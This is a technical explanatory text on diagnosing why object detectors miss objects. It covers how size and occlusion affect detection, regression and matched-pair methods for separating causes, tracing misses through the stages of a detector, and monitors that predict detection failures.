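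Both detectors did badly on heavily occluded objects, but occlusion had the lowest impact of the six properties, tied with truncation for the template-based detector. Hoiem and colleagues explain that the impact was low because heavily occluded objects were rare. Most aeroplanes, for example, were in full view, so the score for unoccluded aeroplanes was close to the score for all aeroplanes.

Even this small impact may overstate how much occlusion lowered the detector's score, because unoccluded objects did not always score highest in their class. The template-based detector scored 0.15 on unoccluded dining tables and 0.42 on moderately occluded ones. Hoiem and colleagues suggest that detectors learn the usual appearance of an object, and tables usually have something in front of them. Across the seven classes, this detector averaged about 0.28 on unoccluded objects, the same as its overall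 score, so detecting every object as well as the unoccluded ones would have improved its score very little.

However, the categories overlap. An object in front of a cat can hide the cat's legs, which affects the "visible parts" result, and can change the proportions of the cat's box, which affects "aspect ratio". Some of the effect of occlusion may therefore appear under other properties. The impact calculation also compares whole groups without holding the other properties constant, so the confounding described above can affect it.

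Size affected both detectors most, but larger objects were not always easier to detect. The template-based detector's score for aeroplanes rose from zero in the smallest size group to 0.64 in the second-largest, then fell to 0.11 in the largest. Very large objects often extended beyond the image or appeared from an unusual angle.

### Objects with no detection at all

Hoiem and colleagues also asked why the detectors missed 30 to 40 per cent of objects even at a confidence threshold so low that it allowed about 1.5 false detections per image. The detectors missed nearly all objects in the smallest group, and about half of the missed objects came from the smallest 30 per cent. If the detectors missed 35 per cent of all objects, they missed about 58 per cent of those in the smallest 30 per cent and 25 per cent of the rest.

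The researchers then measured how well size predicted whether the detector would find an object. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with probability $p$, such as a miss, it is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when a miss is as likely as a detection and 0 when the result is certain. Knowing an object's size lowers the entropy, and the proportion that size explains is this reduction divided by the original entropy. Size explained 20 per cent of the entropy, more than any other property.

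That doesn't mean size caused 20 per cent of the misses. In the invented results at the start of this section, distance explains 31 per cent of the entropy, but removing its effect would prevent 66 per cent of the misses. Occlusion alone explains 18 per cent of the entropy, while distance and occlusion together explain 36 per cent. If you already know an object's distance, you therefore learn little more from knowing whether it is occluded.

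Hoiem and colleagues found that occlusion lowered the detectors' confidence but did not make objects more likely to go completely undetected. Occluded objects could still count as missed at a higher confidence threshold. This difference affects what to repair, because the later steps of a detector can still use a low-scoring box.

Many misses had other explanations. The researchers used size, aspect ratio, occlusion and truncation to predict the template-based detector's confidence in each object, then looked at objects for which the prediction was far too high. These included objects with an unusual appearance, objects seen from an odd angle or rotated in the image, and objects with something in front that disguised their shape.

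### How later papers cite the study

The study by Hoiem and colleagues supports calling size a dominant factor in detector failures, but on occlusion it supports only the claim that heavily occluded objects are hard to detect. According to its introduction, complete robustness to occlusion would improve average precision by only a few per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore overstate the occlusion finding when they write in March 2026 that the study found both size and occlusion to be "dominant factors".

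The misreading is understandable, since the 2012 paper also calls size and occlusion important characteristics when it introduces its results. The misreading also doesn't undermine the monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues propose, which is trained on examples of missed people and doesn't rely on any assumption about why the detector missed them.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) were more cautious in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems. They described the study's results on missed objects as "not particularly conclusive", but thought it clear that detectors miss fewer objects when the objects are larger or less occluded. They understated the evidence on size and overlooked the finding that occlusion did not make objects more likely to go completely undetected.

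Occlusion had a low impact in these photographs, but its impact could be higher on a city street, where heavy occlusion may be much more common. For example, more than a third of the pedestrians that Feifel and colleagues examined were not clearly visible. The impact of a cause has to be recalculated for each detector and each place where it will operate.

### Testing the ranking on newer systems

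Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on much newer models, although neither measures the effect of both size and occlusion on missed objects.

In *BOP-Refer*, Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which process images and text. Each model received a photograph of household or industrial objects and a description such as "the biggest mug", and had to draw a box around each matching object, including any hidden parts. The researchers grouped the 1,400 test descriptions by the visible fraction of the least visible object and by the share of the image that the largest object's box covered.

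The table shows Hoiem and colleagues' two measures applied to the average precision of three leading models. The figures are in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Sensitivity to visibility | Sensitivity to size | Impact of visibility | Impact of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 21.0 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.9 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.7 | 11.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 |

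All three models were more sensitive to visibility than to size, but size had the larger impact, again because its difficult cases were more common. In 83 per cent of the tests, every object was at least 75 per cent visible, whereas only 26 per cent involved an object in the largest size group. The impacts are approximate because not every subgroup includes images from all nine source datasets, and for Gemini 4 Carbon the two are nearly equal. Only 50 tests involved an object less than half visible, so the results for heavy occlusion are uncertain.

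These scores mostly reflect how well the boxes fit. For each model, only 1 to 2 per cent of the objects had no predicted box overlapping them. A model can find a half-hidden mug and still lose points for misjudging the position of its hidden side. In a separate task that required three-dimensional boxes, the main score measured how far the corners of the boxes were from their correct positions. Size had a large effect on this score, and visibility had almost none. Hodan and colleagues note that part of the size effect probably comes from the scoring, which is harsher on small objects.

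The other study, *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild*, measured misses directly. Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) filmed bluebirds at nest boxes in Mexico with fixed cameras. For the failure analysis, they labelled 529 birds in 505 images from four recording sessions. A bird counted as found if a predicted box with a confidence of at least 0.25 overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5.

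The researchers first divided the birds into four groups by size and compared recall. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each of six properties related to the chance of finding a bird, holding the others constant: size, brightness, contrast, background clutter, blur and the number of birds in the image. The regression also allowed for differences between recording sessions.

The table shows the results for the five models. YOLO-World and SAM 3 find objects from a text description, and the researchers tested YOLO-World both with and without further training on bird images. A positive coefficient means a higher value of the property goes with a better chance of finding the bird.

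| Model | Overall recall | Worst size group | Recall gap to best size group | Size coefficient | Brightness coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, trained on birds | 90.6% | Smallest | 21.1 points | 0.24 | −1.37 |
| RT-DETR, trained on birds | 90.4% | Smallest | 15.2 points | −0.04 | −2.95 |
| Mask R-CNN, trained on birds | 96.8% | Largest | 6.1 points | 0.00 | −5.29 |
| YOLO-World, no bird training | 31.6% | Smallest | 33.4 points | 0.64 | −0.38 |
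| SAM 3, no bird training | 90.2% | Smallest | 10.8 points | 0.08 | −2.63 |

RT-DETR's recall was 15 points lower for the smallest birds than for the best size group, but the effect of size almost vanished in the regression. The same happened with SAM 3. Both versions of YOLO-World still found larger birds more often.

Arriaga Santana and colleagues conclude that size alone does not explain the failures. This is plausible, but their regression is weak evidence that size had little effect. Camera positions differed between sessions, so birds may have been smaller in some sessions than in others. If so, controlling for session would also remove part of the effect of size. The range of sizes was narrow too, since no bird was small by COCO's definition and each covered at least roughly 0.1% of the image area.

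The brightness results are another reason for caution. RT-DETR missed the most birds in dark parts of the image, where its recall was 21 points below that of its best brightness group. Yet its negative brightness coefficient implies that misses were more likely in brighter conditions. Such a reversal can happen when several properties vary together, and the regression may be unable to separate their effects. Mask R-CNN missed only about 17 birds, too few to reliably estimate the separate effects of six properties and four sessions. The researchers describe the coefficients as associations, not causal effects.

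The study can't rank size against occlusion because almost all the birds were in full view. It does show that background clutter can matter too, since RT-DETR's largest drop in recall, 23 points, was on images with cluttered backgrounds.

### Cross-tabulation and regression

The simplest way to separate two causes is a table like the one at the start of this section, with a row for every combination of distance and occlusion. It requires no assumption about how the causes interact, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The evaluator can also use it to calculate what the miss rates would be if visible and occluded objects had the same mix of distances. With 900 near and 500 far objects in each group, the detector would miss 16 per cent of the visible objects and 34 per cent of the occluded ones, a gap of 19 points.

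Broad groups can still hide differences. If "far" means anything beyond 40 metres, the far occluded objects may average 80 metres away and the far visible ones 50. Narrower groups reduce this problem but contain fewer objects. Six properties with four levels each would produce 4,096 groups, most of them empty or nearly empty.

Regression can handle more properties because it assumes a particular form for their effects. A simple logistic regression for the probability $p$ of a miss is

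$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{far} + b_2 \cdot \text{occluded}$$

The variables "far" and "occluded" are 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a miss, and under the model, occlusion multiplies these odds by the same amount at every distance. The invented results don't fit this pattern, because occlusion multiplies the odds by 12 for near objects and by only 2.25 for far ones, even though it raises the miss rate by about the same number of percentage points at both distances. A single coefficient for occlusion would describe neither group well, so the evaluator should add a term for objects that are both far and occluded.

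Removing a cause with a large coefficient may prevent few misses if the cause affects few objects. To estimate how many misses removing occlusion would prevent, the evaluator can use the fitted model to predict each object's chance of being missed, change "occluded" to 0 for every object, and predict again. The estimate is the drop in the total number of expected misses. This works only if the model includes the other properties that affect both occlusion and misses, such as distance.

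### Matched pairs

Matching compares each occluded object with a visible object that is otherwise as similar as possible. For pedestrians, the evaluator might require the same estimated full height, a similar pose and the same time of day. Suppose 100 such pairs give these results:

| | Visible person found | Visible person missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Occluded person found** | 60 pairs | 5 pairs |
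| **Occluded person missed** | 20 pairs | 15 pairs |

The detector missed 35 occluded people and 20 visible ones, a difference of 15 points. Only the 25 pairs in which it missed one person but not the other contribute to this difference. An engineer can also look through the 20 of those pairs in which it missed the occluded person, which is harder to do with a regression coefficient.

Some objects have no suitable partner. In the invented results, 300 far objects are occluded and only 200 are visible, so at least 100 occluded ones would drop out unless the evaluator reused some visible objects. If the objects without a partner are the most heavily occluded or the farthest away, the comparison leaves out the hardest cases. Matching also can't correct for properties that nobody recorded, such as the colour of a person's clothes against the background.

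### Controlled edits

A more direct method is to change one property of an image, say by blurring a pedestrian or pasting a car over her legs, and run the detector again. Any difference in the result must come from the edit.

Xue and Kim, in *Granular Analysis of Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), applied edits of this kind to KITTI street scenes, changing the images' blur, brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, both trained on COCO. The table shows Faster R-CNN's scores for vehicles, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve.

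| Vehicles | Light blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.686 | 0.527 | 0.303 |
| Heavily occluded | 0.176 | 0.128 | 0.077 |
| Large | 0.753 | 0.690 | 0.557 |
| Small | 0.604 | 0.416 | 0.188 |

Xue and Kim concluded that distorting the images had a minimal effect compared with heavy occlusion and differences in size. Their results support this for changes in hue and saturation, but not for blur. Going from light to strong blur lowered the score for small vehicles by 0.416, nearly three times the gap between large and small vehicles under light blur. The score for large vehicles fell by only 0.196, so blur and small size were especially harmful together. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between blur and low scores, but they studied natural blur in their video and used a different detector.

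The study's groups are also unsuitable for separating size from occlusion. Xue and Kim grouped objects by the average for the whole image. If a photograph contained one fully visible car and one heavily occluded car, both counted as partly occluded. They analysed size and occlusion separately, so their results do not show how often the small vehicles were also occluded.

Edits can introduce new problems. A pasted car may have sharp edges or lighting that doesn't match the scene, and the detector may react to these flaws instead of the hidden body parts. In the classification experiments by Kassaw and colleagues, accuracy depended heavily on the kind of artificial occluder. An engineer can check for this by pasting the same car beside the pedestrian, where it hides nothing. If the detector still misses the pedestrian more often than in the unedited image, the edit is part of the cause.

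### Simulation

A simulator can change distance and occlusion independently, which is rarely possible on real streets. An engineer could place the same pedestrian 20 and 60 metres from the camera, each time with and without a parked car in front of her. Repeating this in 500 scenes would give 2,000 images in which distance and occlusion are uncorrelated. Onyenweaku and colleagues used paired CARLA scenes to vary occlusion alone in the same way.

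The parked car should hide the same fraction of the pedestrian at both distances. If the car stays next to the camera while she moves farther away, it will hide more of her, and distance and occlusion will be linked again.

The main weakness of simulation is that a detector may respond differently to rendered images than to real ones. An engineer can test this by recreating some real scenes in the simulator and checking whether the detector misses the same objects. A simulation also doesn't show how often each situation occurs on the road. If occlusion raises the miss rate by 20 percentage points, it adds 10 misses per 1,000 pedestrians when 5 per cent of them are occluded, and 80 when 40 per cent are. The engineer therefore has to combine the simulated effect with counts from real streets to estimate how many misses a fix would prevent.

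## Finding which part of the detector failed

To find out which part of a detector to repair, an engineer has to save the detector's intermediate results and check at which step each missed object dropped out. The engineer can't identify the faulty part from the final output, or from knowing that the detector misses distant, half-hidden pedestrians.

### Five ways to lose an object

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, worked out such a check for detectors that use anchors. They call the possible failures "false negative mechanisms":

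| Mechanism | What happened |
|---|---|
| Proposal process | No candidate box fitted the object |
| Regressor | A candidate fitted, but the step that adjusts boxes moved it off the object |
| Interclass classification | A box fitted, but the classifier took the object for another class |
| Background classification | A box fitted, but no class scored above the confidence threshold |
| Classifier calibration | A box fitted and scored high enough for the right class, but non-maximum suppression deleted it |

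The procedure requires the missed object's true box, every candidate box before and after adjustment, and all the class scores. A box fits if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The confidence threshold is 0.3.

1. Does any adjusted box fit the object? If not, go to step 4.
2. Does any fitting box score at least 0.3 for the right class? If so, the mechanism is classifier calibration.
3. Does any fitting box score at least 0.3 for a wrong class? If so, it is interclass classification. If not, it is background classification.
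4. Did any candidate fit before adjustment? If so, the mechanism is the regressor. If not, it is the proposal process.

Suppose Faster R-CNN has missed a pedestrian 80 pixels wide and 200 tall. Two adjusted boxes overlap her, both exactly as wide as she is. Box A covers the top 164 pixels of her body and box B only the top 86.

| Box | IoU with pedestrian | Score for person | Score for bicycle | Score for background |
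|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Box A fits, so the answer at step 1 is yes. It scores too low for "person" at step 2 and for "bicycle" at step 3, so the mechanism is background classification. The detector outputs only box B. TIDE uses only this output, so it would classify the miss as a localization error, even though the detector had a well-placed box but scored it too low.

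If box A had scored 0.35 for "bicycle", the failure mechanism would be interclass classification. If box A did not exist, the mechanism would depend on whether any candidate had fitted her before adjustment.

The procedure identifies one failed step, but fixing that step may not be enough to detect the object. If the engineer lowered the threshold to 0.2, box A would pass it. But box B would still score higher, and the two boxes have an IoU of 86/164, or 0.52, so suppression with a limit of 0.5 would delete box A. The pedestrian would still be missed, and the failed step would now be classifier calibration.

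That last label can mislead in crowds. When suppression deletes the accurate box around a person standing behind someone else, the procedure attributes the miss to the classifier's calibration, even though the classifier may have scored both people reasonably.

### Results for two older detectors

Miller and colleagues applied the procedure to the objects that Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet missed in COCO's validation images. The table breaks down these misses. Both designs are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

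| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Proposal process | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Interclass classification | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Classifier calibration | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% |

(The paper lists a miss rate of 30.0 per cent beside this breakdown for Faster R-CNN and doesn't explain the difference from the 28.8 per cent it gives elsewhere.)

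Part of the contrast between the detectors comes from Faster R-CNN's two-stage design. Its first stage passes on only 1,000 anchors, so if the one that fits a pedestrian ranks 1,001st, the procedure records a proposal failure. RetinaNet has no such cut, so a similarly low rating there counts as background classification. The detectors differ much less when the two categories are combined, accounting for 78 per cent of misses in Faster R-CNN and 84 per cent in RetinaNet.

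The step that adjusts boxes was almost never at fault, even though TIDE attributed about 40 per cent of the misses to poor localization, sometimes combined with a wrong class. Most of these missed objects had a well-placed box, like box A, that the classifier scored too low. An engineer who relied on TIDE alone might have started with the wrong component, although a better fit for box B would also have detected the pedestrian.

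Using a larger feature extractor in either network changed each mechanism's share on COCO by less than two percentage points. Miller and colleagues don't treat feature extraction as a mechanism, because it neither locates nor classifies anything. Poor features could still cause a failure at any later step.

### Differences between datasets

The second study by Miller and colleagues covered the first five datasets below. The last two come from the earlier paper and consist of images that robots collected.

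| Dataset | Contents | Faster R-CNN miss rate | RetinaNet miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Everyday photographs | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| Pascal VOC | Everyday photographs | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| ExDark | Scenes in poor light | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| COD10K | Camouflaged animals and people | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at unusual angles and in unusual places | 52.7% | 45.4% |
| iCubWorld | Books, bottles and cups that a person rotated in front of a robot | 37.5% | 48.5% |
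| SubT | Underground search for people and equipment | 17.2% | 16.5% |

Background classification was the most common mechanism in four of the first five datasets. The exception was ObjectNet, whose photographs each show one prominent object, often at an odd angle. Miller and colleagues suggest that detectors are less likely to mistake a prominent object for background and more likely to mistake an oddly angled one for another class.

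In nearly all the datasets, the objects lost at the proposal or regressor step tended to be small. COCO has many small objects, which would explain why it had more proposal failures than the other datasets. Even so, most of the small missed objects may have had a candidate that the detector classified as background, since that failure was far more common overall.

The objects that the detectors confused with another class tended to be large. A large box is more likely to contain other objects, such as the chairs and bowls in a dining table's box. Miller and colleagues think these other objects cause the classification errors, but they did not test this explanation.

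*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes a case of class confusion among large objects. SAM 3 covered 79.5 per cent of the trailers and 77 per cent of the pedestrians in a set of driving scenes, but average precision, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.009 for trailers and 0.637 for pedestrians. SAM 3 often gave a trailer a higher score as a "truck" than as a "trailer". The scoring rule also contributed, because an estimated centre too close to the visible end of a 12-metre vehicle can be farther from the true centre than the rule permits.

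Some patterns held for only one detector. Faster R-CNN mistook most of the sheep it missed for other classes, while RetinaNet mistook most of the sheep it missed for background. A diagnosis for one detector therefore may not apply to another.

The misses on the two robot datasets differed from those on COCO in opposite ways. On iCubWorld, interclass classification accounted for about 56 per cent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64 per cent of RetinaNet's, up 44 and 55 percentage points from COCO. On SubT, background classification accounted for 83 per cent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95 per cent of RetinaNet's. Miller and colleagues conclude that why a detector misses objects on a benchmark doesn't reliably predict why it will miss them on a robot.

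The SubT figures are shares of a smaller number of misses, so they cannot be compared directly with the COCO figures. Multiplying each share by the miss rate shows that Faster R-CNN missed about 17 per cent of all objects in COCO and 14 per cent of those in SubT because it classified them as background. Confusion with the background was therefore no more frequent underground, and its share grew because the other failures nearly disappeared. The researchers had also trained the SubT detectors on about 28,000 images from the robot team's own collection, with nine classes instead of 80, so the robot's surroundings were not the only difference.

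### Low scores or missing candidates

Two studies from 2026 examined newer detectors and came to different conclusions about where objects drop out.

Sadoun, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *SparseVoxelDet*, built a detector that finds drones with an event camera. Each pixel of such a camera reports changes in brightness as they happen, so a pixel that sees no change produces no data. The detector does not use anchors, but it does use non-maximum suppression. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, it missed 15,215 of 121,982 labelled drones, or 12.5 per cent. The researchers assigned each miss to one cause in a fixed order:

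| Cause | Missed drones | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A well-placed box scored below the threshold | 10,285 | 67.6% |
| A box scored high enough but had an IoU below 0.5 | 3,304 | 21.7% |
| Suppression removed the box | 1,319 | 8.7% |
| No candidate overlapped the drone at all | 302 | 2.0% |
| Another box outranked a sufficient one | 5 | under 0.1% |

The 2.0 per cent is not comparable with the 20 per cent figure for proposal failures in Faster R-CNN. Sadoun and colleagues counted a candidate as absent only if nothing overlapped the drone, whereas Miller and colleagues required an IoU of 0.5 to count one as present.

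None of the 302 drones without a candidate had any active pixels inside their labelled boxes. A comparison group of 302 detected drones had at least 14 active pixels each, with a median of 232. This detector computes features only where there are active pixels, so it is unlikely to produce a candidate where the camera recorded nothing.

The results cover only one class, one dataset and one kind of sensor, and three-quarters of the detected drones were at most 41 pixels across. The researchers also used these recordings to choose the final version of the network. Every frame contained a drone, so the results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm over an empty sky. An ordinary camera records a value at every pixel, so missing candidates in its images could have quite different causes.

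Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) report contrary evidence in *ContextShift*. They cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them onto other backgrounds and tested Faster R-CNN, YOLO26 and three DETR-type detectors. In 1,079 images with one object each, misses rose by between 90 per cent (Deformable DETR) and 227 per cent (Faster R-CNN).

They then checked whether any candidate reached an IoU of 0.5 with the object, whatever its score. They sorted the new backgrounds into five groups by how often the object's class normally appears in such scenes. In the least typical group, the proportion of objects with such a candidate fell by 22.5 per cent compared with the original photographs, while the average best score fell by only 3.3 per cent. In the middle group, the proportion fell by 3.6 per cent and the score barely changed. Shrinking or rotating objects within their original photographs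 also reduced the proportion more than the score. Lowering the threshold recovered only some of the missed objects.

This comparison probably understates the drop in scores, because Zlotnikov and colleagues could compare only objects that had a candidate both before and after the change. The average excluded objects whose candidates vanished, which were presumably the hardest ones. Pasting can also leave visible flaws, but the researchers found the same trends when they varied the blending method, and unedited COCO photographs also showed more misses in untypical scenes.

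The two studies can both be right, because a pasted object is outside its usual surroundings, unlike a small drone against the sky. But they rule out the general claim that modern detectors nearly always find an object and only score it too low.

### Detectors without anchors or suppression

The procedure has to change for DETR-type detectors. They have no anchors to check at step 4, and the classifier calibration check and the suppression step do not apply.

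Low scores are also harder to interpret in detection transformers. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) found in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* that several queries often place accurate boxes around the same object. Training rewards only one query per object, so one gives a meaningful score and the rest score close to zero, even when their boxes are good.

Their analysis of a single object shows why. Let $P$ be the probability that training pairs a given query with the object, and $w$ the weight that training gives to errors on unpaired queries, typically 0.1. If the object's class is certain, the score that minimises the expected training error is

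$$s = \frac{P}{P + w(1-P)}$$

A query with a 50 per cent chance of being matched to an object should score 0.91, and one with a 1 per cent chance should score 0.09, even though the object is present in both cases. A score of 0.09 on a well-placed box therefore doesn't prove that the network classified a pedestrian as background, because another query may have been matched to the pedestrian.

An adapted procedure could run as follows:

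1. Check whether any query's final box fits the missed object.
2. If one does, look for a fitting box that scores above the threshold for a wrong class. That indicates class confusion.
3. If there is none, use the training rule to pair the object with a query and record that query's score. A score just below the threshold suggests doubt about the object, while a score near zero suggests that no query took it on.
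4. If no final box fits, repeat the check on the boxes from earlier layers. A box that fitted earlier and then moved away corresponds to a regressor failure. If none ever fitted, no query located the object.

The fourth step is feasible, since Park and colleagues obtained boxes from earlier layers by applying the network's final output step to them. Some newer designs, such as RT-DETR, choose their starting queries from the highest-scoring image features, so the engineer would also need to check whether that selection discarded the object. A detector that keeps only a fixed number of its best boxes needs a similar check at the end.

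Miller and colleagues left transformer detectors to future work, and later studies have covered only parts of the problem. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested whether candidates existed but did not trace each miss to a step. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructed images from the data at successive stages of DETR. In its examples, a bicycle and some potted plants that DETR missed faded gradually across the stages, which suggests that the network had some information about them early on. But an object can also fade because the reconstruction method fails to restore weak information.

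*Enhancing Your Trained DETRs with Box Refinement* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) corrected DETR's output instead. The researchers paired its predictions with the labelled objects and replaced either the boxes or the classes with the true ones. Perfect boxes raised AP by 24.8 points and perfect classes by 3.7. The experiment shows what limits AP but doesn't count missed objects. COCO's AP also rewards tight boxes, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that classifiers cause most misses.

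### Tracing misses through a video system

Detection is often only the first step of a larger system, and later steps can lose people the detector found. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) studied systems that count people crossing a virtual line in a video. A detector draws boxes around people, a tracker links the boxes into paths, and rules determine which paths count as crossings. The researchers had noticed the problem in football stadium tunnels, where their system matched 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly hidden.

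They used MOT20, a set of crowded videos with labelled paths, to find out where crossings were missed. On two videos they had set aside to confirm their findings, three trackers that shared one detector recovered 93 to 97 per cent of crossings by people at least 75 per cent visible, but only 18 to 33 per cent of crossings by people less than 25 per cent visible.

ByteTrack, one of the three, missed 287 of these low-visibility crossings:

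| Where the crossing went missing | Crossings |
|---|---|
| No nearby box that GateTrace could link to the person | 117 |
| Linked boxes, but their path never crossed the line | 52 |
| A crossing, but no reliable link to the right person | 54 |
| A path that did not go far enough past the line to satisfy the rules | 34 |
| Other reasons | 30 |

Removing the later checks recovered few of the missed crossings. On the other two videos, ByteTrack found 95 of the 180 low-visibility crossings without these checks, up from 83, but the share of its reports that matched a listed crossing fell from 90 to 66 per cent. The list had left out some brief crossings, and adding them raised the share to 79 per cent.

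Better boxes would help far more. Another system recovered 184 of 427 low-visibility crossings on the confirmation videos with its own detections, and 412 when He and colleagues gave its tracker the labelled boxes. The 412 is an upper limit, because the labelled boxes include legs and feet that are hidden from any detector.

GateTrace doesn't include an analysis of the detector's internals, so the cause of the 117 crossings without a linked box is unknown. Each could result from a missed person, a badly placed box, or two people too close together to tell apart. An engineer would need to run a procedure like Miller and colleagues' on those frames to find out which. The study also covers only four videos, and many of the crossings in each share the same scene.

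### Rejected candidates and absent ones

When a detector finds an object but scores it too low, it still produces a box and a score. An engineer can then lower the threshold, retrain the classifier on such cases, or pass the rejected candidates to a monitor. All three measures need a candidate box that covers the object, so they don't help when the detector never produced one.

When Sadoun and colleagues lowered their threshold from 0.25 to 0.10, recall rose from 87.5 to 91.5 per cent, which recovered about a third of the missed drones. But precision fell from 85.4 to 65.1 per cent, as false detections rose from about 18,000 to about 60,000.

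Lowering the score threshold only for distant objects may work better. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) proposes this, and reports that many correct boxes around distant objects score only 0.3 to 0.6.

A rejected candidate is useful only if it scores higher than background boxes. RetinaNet's anchors are so dense that some box will fit almost any object, whether or not the network responded to it. If the best box on a missed pedestrian scores 0.04 and thousands of boxes on bare road score the same, the score can't distinguish the pedestrian from the road. The engineer should therefore compare the scores of missed objects with those of background boxes in the same images.

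For the same reason, Miller and colleagues' case for using the ratings from Faster R-CNN's first stage to warn of misses is weaker than it looks. They observe that the first stage had picked out the object in every case of background classification. But the procedure assigns a miss to this category only if a fitting box came through the first stage, so the observation follows largely from the definition. The case is also weaker because most of the 1,000 candidates in a typical image cover no object.

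Even when the detector produces no candidate for an object, an earlier step may contain evidence of it. In Faster R-CNN, an anchor that fits the object may have ranked just outside the top 1,000, which the engineer can check by rerunning the image with a higher limit. In DETR, the features may contain a weak sign of the object that no query used, and some monitors read these features directly.

Sometimes a missed drone leaves no trace in the frame. Of the 302 drones without a candidate, 166 also produced no events in the two frames on either side. A better classifier or a monitor inside the network could not have found these 166 from those frames, and only a longer stretch of video or a second sensor might have. The other 136 produced events in a neighbouring frame, so a system that combined several frames would have had something to detect.

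## Designing a monitor for missed objects

A detector outputs no box for a pedestrian it misses, so a monitor needs another source of evidence. It can read the detector's internal features, run a second network on the same image, or calculate how likely the detector was to miss someone at a given place. The findings on size and occlusion help an engineer choose among these sources and test the monitor.

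### Why novelty and confidence are weak warnings

Many monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. This makes sense for a detector trained on summer streets and then used in a snowstorm. It is less useful for small and occluded people, because the training data contain many of them. In COCO's validation images, for example, about a quarter of the labelled objects are partly hidden. Ferreira and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, and they recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

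A low confidence score on an output box may reveal a doubtful detection, but it describes an object that the detector has found. Scores could still help if they fell whenever something was hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested this with three models that find objects from a text description. In 300 simulated scenes, 3 to 12 similar objects stood between the camera and a target, such as a soup can. The simulator counted the target's visible pixels. At least 40 were visible in every scene with 3 objects in front, but in only 12 per cent of scenes with 12 objects.

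| Model | Correlation between confidence and visibility | Mean confidence, 3 objects | Mean confidence, 12 objects | Confident detections on the target, 3 objects | On the target, 12 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 29% | 0% |
| OWLv2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 100% | 0% |
| SAM 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

Grounding DINO's confidence barely changed because its best box was on another object of the same kind. The other two models became less confident, but their remaining detections were also on the wrong objects. In real video, Grounding DINO's mean confidence fell from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 for mostly hidden ones. It still reported a detection in 99 per cent of the 138 frames with a mostly hidden object, and 94 per cent of those boxes missed the object.

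Low confidence doesn't reliably indicate occlusion either. As a ring of simulated objects grew around the target without hiding it, the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO was confident fell from 100 to about 40 per cent.

These experiments used the highest score in each image and considered only one particular object, while a car has to find every pedestrian. The problem still occurs in crowds, because a score of 0.9 for the person in front gives no information about the person behind.

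### How KGFP works

Zimmermann and colleagues designed Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP) to predict misses directly. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from unlabelled photographs. (The detector called DINO, mentioned in the section on size, is a different network.) KGFP processes each photograph in six steps:

1. YOLOv8 runs as usual, and KGFP copies its three feature maps.
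2. Attention layers, which let parts of a network exchange information, relate the three maps to one another. KGFP then adds them into a single map.
3. DINO turns the same photograph into 768 numbers that describe the whole scene.
4. More attention layers relate different areas of the combined map to one another and to DINO's description.
5. Two small networks reduce the combined map and DINO's description to 64 numbers each.
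6. KGFP measures the angle between these two lists and rejects the photograph if the angle is too large.

For lists $a$ and $b$, the last step uses the cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. KGFP accepts an image if the similarity is above 0.843, which means the angle between the lists is less than about 33 degrees.

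Each training image is marked "unsafe" if YOLOv8 missed at least one labelled person, using a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a required IoU of 0.5, and "safe" otherwise. Training makes the two lists more similar for safe images and less similar for unsafe ones, without changing YOLOv8 or DINO.

KGFP learned from the same COCO images used to train YOLOv8, and its threshold was set on a tenth of them. A detector usually makes fewer errors on its own training images, so these images may misrepresent its later failures. A safer design would train the monitor and set its threshold on images the detector has never processed.

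### What KGFP achieved

Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP on 2,693 COCO validation images and on COCO-O, a collection of cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. They compared it with three novelty detectors that use YOLOv8's features. KNN measures the distance to similar training images, ViM detects features outside the usual directions of variation, and GRAM checks whether relationships between features are within their normal range. They also compared it with DINO-MLP, a set of simple networks trained on the failure labels with only DINO's description as input.

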